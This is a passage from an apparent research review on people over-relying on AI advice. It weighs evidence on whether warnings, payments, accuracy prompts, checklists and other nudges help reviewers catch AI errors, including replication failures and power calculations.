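| First experiment: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
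| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |

The general warning cut over-reliance by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 22), so reviewers caught more of the AI's errors. It did not make them noticeably more reluctant to accept good advice in this task. They rejected between 1% and 2% of the AI's correct labels whether or not they had read the warning.

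The paper also argues that emphasising the AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this (13% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Within single blocks of trials, the only significant difference was in the second half of the AI-assisted task, between people told "20% wrong" and people given no information about accuracy. The group given no information followed more of the AI's wrong labels as the task went on, while the "20% wrong" group stayed about as cautious as at first. The message may therefore have stopped people from growing complacent, though the second experiment did not show the same change over time.

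People may already have known the information in the message. At the end of the first experiment, those who had read nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. They evidently knew that the AI made mistakes, but had followed more of them. A warning may work by making people think about errors as they decide, as well as by telling them something new.

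In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a comparison group of 78 people who classified all the samples without AI help, while 165 others had it. The warning gave some protection against the AI's biased advice, but people with the AI still made more errors than those without it.

People could spot these errors at a glance because the evidence was on the screen, so a small increase in suspicion was enough to change their decisions. A warning would probably help less with errors that take knowledge to recognise, such as the rule-based errors in the emissions study. This may be why the warnings in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* did not protect people from specific false content.

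### When mistakes cost money

Accountability cues are prompts to imagine that a mistake will have consequences. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of real consequences. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always leave a question unanswered or say that they didn't know. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

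In the first two experiments, which had no rewards or penalties, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments had 2,508 participants, some of whom earned $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The last of these is closest to ordinary AI review because the AI's answer appeared automatically. It also showed a reminder of the payments at every question. The last row of the table follows from the other two rows.

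| | No AI, no payments | No AI, payments | AI, no payments | AI, payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Wrong answer | 38% | 34% | 92% | 79% |

Payments doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw the AI's advice, but that share was still about half the share among people without AI. Payments also made people slightly more likely to decline to answer, though they still declined far less often than people who had never seen the advice. The other two experiments, in which people had to request the advice, had similar results. Payments reduced the average number of requests across the six questions from 5.4 to 4.9 in one experiment and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other.

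The payments punished this behaviour. Someone who said "I don't know" to everything would have lost nothing. For people who saw the AI's answers, the average result was

6 × $0.10 × (0.14 − 0.79) = −$0.39

or a loss of 39 cents, compared with a loss of about 4 cents for people without AI. The basic payment for taking part was only £0.30, so 39 cents was a large sum by comparison, even if it was too small to matter much to most people.

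Confidence probably explains much of this. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, but 17% of their answers were right. Answering therefore usually seemed worthwhile to them. Larger penalties do little for people who don't think they are making a mistake, and the same limit presumably applies to accountability. A warning addresses the mistaken belief, which may be why a single sentence could help in the tissue experiments when being responsible did not help in hiring.

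Marcoccia and colleagues expected the AI to weaken the effect of payments on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they detected no such weakening in any of the three experiments. Payments and the AI had largely separate effects, and the AI's effect was much larger.

Some of the extra correct answers may have come from looking up the films rather than from people's own judgement. Participants were online, and the researchers did not record whether they looked anything up. Payments did not improve accuracy among people without AI in the last two experiments, so people were not simply looking up more answers whenever money was at stake. Those who saw a doubtful AI answer could still have been more likely to check it elsewhere, as a careful reviewer should.

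Losing 10 cents for each mistake is also a much clearer incentive than the emissions study's bonus, which most people could not expect to win. That may be why payments had a detectable effect here and the bonus did not.

These experiments don't show how payments would affect people using an AI that is usually right, because the model was wrong so often that ignoring it was nearly always an improvement. With a better model, the same incentive could lead people to check more carefully or to trust the AI more than themselves, since following it would usually be the best way to earn the reward.

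## Do the effects of brief prompts replicate and last in routine work?

Some brief prompts replicate, but later estimates are usually smaller than the first, and few studies follow people beyond a single session. The best-tested prompt asks people to judge the accuracy of one headline before they decide what news to share. Pooled data support it, but when researchers tried similar prompts on Facebook, they could detect an effect only in the first hour. Two other well-known ideas, signing an honesty statement at the top of a form and printing problems in hard-to-read type, made no detectable difference in much larger replications.

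### How far to trust one small study

Suppose that reviewers catch 50% of an AI's errors without a prompt and 60% with it. A researcher tests 50 people with the prompt and 50 without, and each person judges one faulty output. The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 percentage points, which is as large as the effect itself. The difference is statistically significant only if it reaches 1.96 × 9.9 ≈ 19 points, and that will happen about 17% of the time. The researcher would need about 385 people per group to detect the effect 80% of the time.

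The small study can therefore reach significance only if it finds an effect about twice as large as the real one, and its significant results would average about 25 points. A repeat of the same size would fail to reach significance 83% of the time, so a failed small replication is also weak evidence.

The chance that a positive result is real also depends on what share of the tested prompts work. Suppose researchers test 100 prompts in this way and only 10 work. About two of those 10 will produce a significant improvement, and by chance so will about two of the other 90. A positive result is then roughly as likely to be false as true. If half of the prompts work, nearly nine in ten positive results will be real.

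Most experiments collect several judgements from each person. This helps less than it seems to, because a careful person tends to catch many errors and a careless one few. If *m* is the number of judgements per person and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same person, each person is worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent judgements. With ten judgements and a correlation of 0.2, that is 10 / 2.8 = 3.6, so about 108 people per group would be enough. Further judgements add little, since nobody can be worth more than 1 / 0.2 = 5. A researcher who treated all ten judgements as independent would find a significant effect of a useless prompt about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

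### A question about accuracy before sharing news

Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, asked 856 American adults how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. A randomly chosen group first judged whether an unrelated headline was accurate. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.8 times as large in this group as among the other participants.

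The ratio is large mainly because the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines started close to zero. Without the question, the gap was not statistically significant. The question widened it by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a point on the six-point scale that people used.

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with a few newer headlines. Their first sample of 701 people had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. The gap widened by only 0.005, which could easily be chance (p = .67). Under the rules of the replication programme, they then recruited 882 more people. In the combined sample the gap widened by 0.015 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.027). They call this about half the original effect, but it is only 38% of the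 original 0.039.

Since the combined figure is 0.015, the second batch alone must have shown an increase of about 0.023, five times that of the first. People in both batches came from the same panel and answered the same questions. Chance can easily produce a difference like this, even with hundreds in each batch.

The question also had different effects in the original study and the repeat. In the original, it made people more willing to share true headlines, whereas in the repeat it made them less willing to share false ones. Their willingness to share true headlines also fell slightly in the repeat, though that could be due to chance.

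*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) made the evidence much stronger by combining all 20 relevant experiments that the researchers' group had completed from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven were unpublished, so the average doesn't depend on which studies journals accepted. Accuracy prompts reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines by 10%, and the single-headline question alone reduced it by 8%. The prompts did not detectably change willingness to share true headlines, so the effect looks like better discrimination rather than general caution. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel, Rathje and colleagues), supporters and critics of the method analysed 21 studies together and found that the prompts improved discrimination in all 70 versions of the analysis.

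The prompts help only with falsehoods that people can recognise. Pennycook and Rand found that the less plausible a headline seemed to other people, the more the prompts reduced willingness to share it (an average correlation of 0.77). In the eight experiments that checked whether participants were paying attention, the prompts had no detectable benefit for the third of participants who failed most of the checks. The same limits probably apply to prompts for reviewers.

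### How long the effect lasts

The effect seems fairly durable within a session. Pennycook and Rand checked eight experiments, each with 20 to 30 headlines, and found that the effect was slightly larger for the first four headlines but still clearly present for the later ones.

Lin and Pennycook (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report two trials that measured what people actually shared. In the first, which covered 33 million Facebook users, people in the treatment groups saw an average of about three reminders to think about accuracy over three weeks, in place of ordinary adverts. In the hour after the first reminder, people who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6% less likely to share any. This was a drop of 0.057 percentage points from about 2.2%, or one fewer person for every 1,750 or so assigned to see the reminder.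 The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks, which is unsurprising if a reminder works for an hour and appears about once a week.

The second trial tested more frequent reminders on 75,763 Twitter users. The treatment group saw about three a day for at least eight days, in 50 versions so that users wouldn't learn to ignore them. Active users who had previously shared misinformation became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content. Repetition can apparently sustain a small effect for about a week, at least when the prompt keeps changing. But prompts in review software usually keep the same wording.

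The choice of time window can also distort results like these. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two Twitter campaigns that showed 967,640 users either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. Neither campaign produced a meaningful change in sharing, but measuring over one hour, six hours or 24 hours could give significant effects in opposite directions. An effect that appears in only one window therefore needs to be replicated, even when the sample is very large.

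### Signing an honesty statement first

In 2012, Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. By 2020, other peer-reviewed papers had cited the finding 345 times, and governments had tried to use it on their own forms, according to *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote the 2020 one.

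The original evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. The laboratory experiments had about 30 people per group, so an effect had to be at least half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The two reported effects on how much students overstated their performance were 1.05 and 0.53 standard deviations.

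Kristal and colleagues ran six new experiments with 5,794 people, including a direct replication, with 1,235 people, of the first laboratory experiment. None showed that signing first made people more honest. The six estimates ranged from 0.05 standard deviations less cheating to 0.11 more.

They also noticed that, in the insurance data, cars in the group that signed at the bottom had been driven an average of 15,342 miles more than cars in the other group before the experiment began. If the insurer had assigned so many customers at random, a gap of even 3,000 miles would have been very unlikely. Data Colada, a blog that examines research methods, later published evidence that someone had fabricated the field data. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a note in *Living #100* by Mazar, one of the paper's authors.

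Honesty statements may still work, because the new experiments mainly tested where people sign them. But there is no good evidence that moving a reviewer's declaration to the start of a task would make the review more careful.

### Hard-to-read type

Researchers have also tried to make people think harder by making text harder to read. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read the puzzles in normal type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small grey type.

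Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment on hard-to-read type with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across more than 7,000 participants, hard-to-read type made no detectable difference to how many puzzles people solved, although it slowed them down slightly. A delay is therefore poor evidence that a forcing step has made reviewers think, because they may be spending the extra time getting through the step.

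### What the average nudge achieves

Most of these prompts are nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined hundreds of results and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. In two replies in the same journal, researchers corrected the data for publication bias and found far smaller averages.

| Analysis of the same data | Average effect (standard deviations) |
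|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.43 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |

The first reply, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, left open whether nudges overall have an average effect, although its title could be misread as saying they don't. In the main analysis, the data were about equally likely with or without such an effect. The paper found strong evidence against an average effect of nudges that provide information, and moderate evidence against one for nudges that offer assistance, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults. Most prompts for reviewers resemble the information and assistance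 nudges. Judgement first may be closer to a structural nudge, because it changes the order in which the reviewer does things.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. In the second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), Szaszi, Higney and colleagues point out that the effects vary widely. Even if publication bias were severe, 95% of effects would lie within about one standard deviation of the average, a range that includes large benefits and serious harm. Some of that variation may come from publication bias. Data Colada argues that averages across such different nudges are meaningless, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly notes that an average doesn't give the effect of any specific intervention.

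The size of the average effect is still uncertain, even with more data. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies, with an average effect of 0.27. Correcting for publication bias gave 0.29 with one method and 0.004 with another. Because the estimate depends so much on the correction method, it makes more sense to look at trials that nobody selected for their results.

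For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of every trial run by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges in these trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

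DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. The academic average also depends heavily on one doubtful paper about telling shoppers that organic bananas cost the same as regular ones. Data Colada calculates that removing it lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

The government trials still show a real benefit, and a gain of 1.4 points can be worthwhile when changing a letter costs almost nothing. But an organisation shouldn't expect the published effect. Vicente and Matute found that a warning reduced over-reliance by 12 points. If that reduction shrank in the same proportion as the nudge effects, it would be about 2 points. That estimate is probably too low, because they preregistered their experiments and most of the shrinkage among nudges came from selective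 publication. The reduction could still be much smaller than 12 points in ordinary work, where errors are rarer and harder to spot.

### What happened when Ontario adopted surgical checklists

Surgical checklists are an example of a promising procedure that became compulsory. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist, which surgical teams used to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

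Ontario later required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
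| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the near-halving in the first study falls well outside it.

The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so the effects of other improvements during the same months would have been attributed to the checklist, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was lower than the rate in the first study's hospitals after it.

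Surgical teams may also have used the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part and had help introducing it, whereas Ontario's hospitals were required to use it. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but staff can complete the form without stopping to listen. A trial in Norway suggests that a carefully introduced checklist can reduce complications. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted one, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

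These data can't show how much each explanation contributed. Empty compliance is probably the most relevant to AI review, because a lone reviewer can answer an on-screen question with even less thought than a surgical team gives to a checklist read aloud.

### Prompts that appear every day

People might stop noticing a prompt because they have seen it many times, or because it rarely contains useful information. Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for both effects in the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software displayed alerts and reminders. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not detectably weaken over time. The number of uninformative prompts seems to have mattered more than how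 long clinicians had been exposed to them.

Repetition can also build habits. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research on reports that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. After the reports stopped, their effect faded by only 10% to 20% a year. The review also makes an untested prediction that nudges suit choices people make once, such as joining a pension scheme, better than behaviour they must produce afresh each time. Reviewing is the second kind, because each invoice needs its own careful check.

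### When errors are rare

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Most experiments on AI review include far more AI errors than a good system would make. In the meal and emissions studies, for example, at least a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants had frequent reminders that checking could catch errors. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in 100 outputs may go days without finding an error, and will probably miss a larger share of errors than the participants did, with or without a prompt.

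Wolfe and colleagues later found that when targets were rare, people mainly became less willing to report them, but not much worse at telling them from other objects. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. For AI reviewers, the equivalent would be regular practice on outputs with known errors, which takes more effort to organise than adding a question to a screen.

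When errors are rare, reviewers also spend more time on a prompt for each extra error they catch. Suppose a question takes 20 seconds to answer and raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. If the AI is wrong on one output in 100, reviewers must answer the question 1,000 times to catch one extra error, which takes more than five and a half hours. If the AI is wrong on one output in four, they must answer it 40 times, which takes about 13 minutes. The question would have to be very effective, or the errors very serious, to justify asking it about every output of an accurate system.

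Testing such a prompt in routine work would be hard for the same reason. Even if every judgement were independent, a trial would need about 385 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point improvement. With one error per 100 outputs, each group would need about 38,500 outputs, and someone would have to check all of them thoroughly to find the errors that reviewers missed. Planting known errors would reduce the work, but it would also make errors more common and so change the behaviour the trial was meant to measure.

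Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs, Ghosh and colleagues tested assumption questions, and Vicente and Matute tested warnings. Their experiments avoided this problem by including many errors in a single session, so they cannot show whether a reviewer would still read the prompt three months later.
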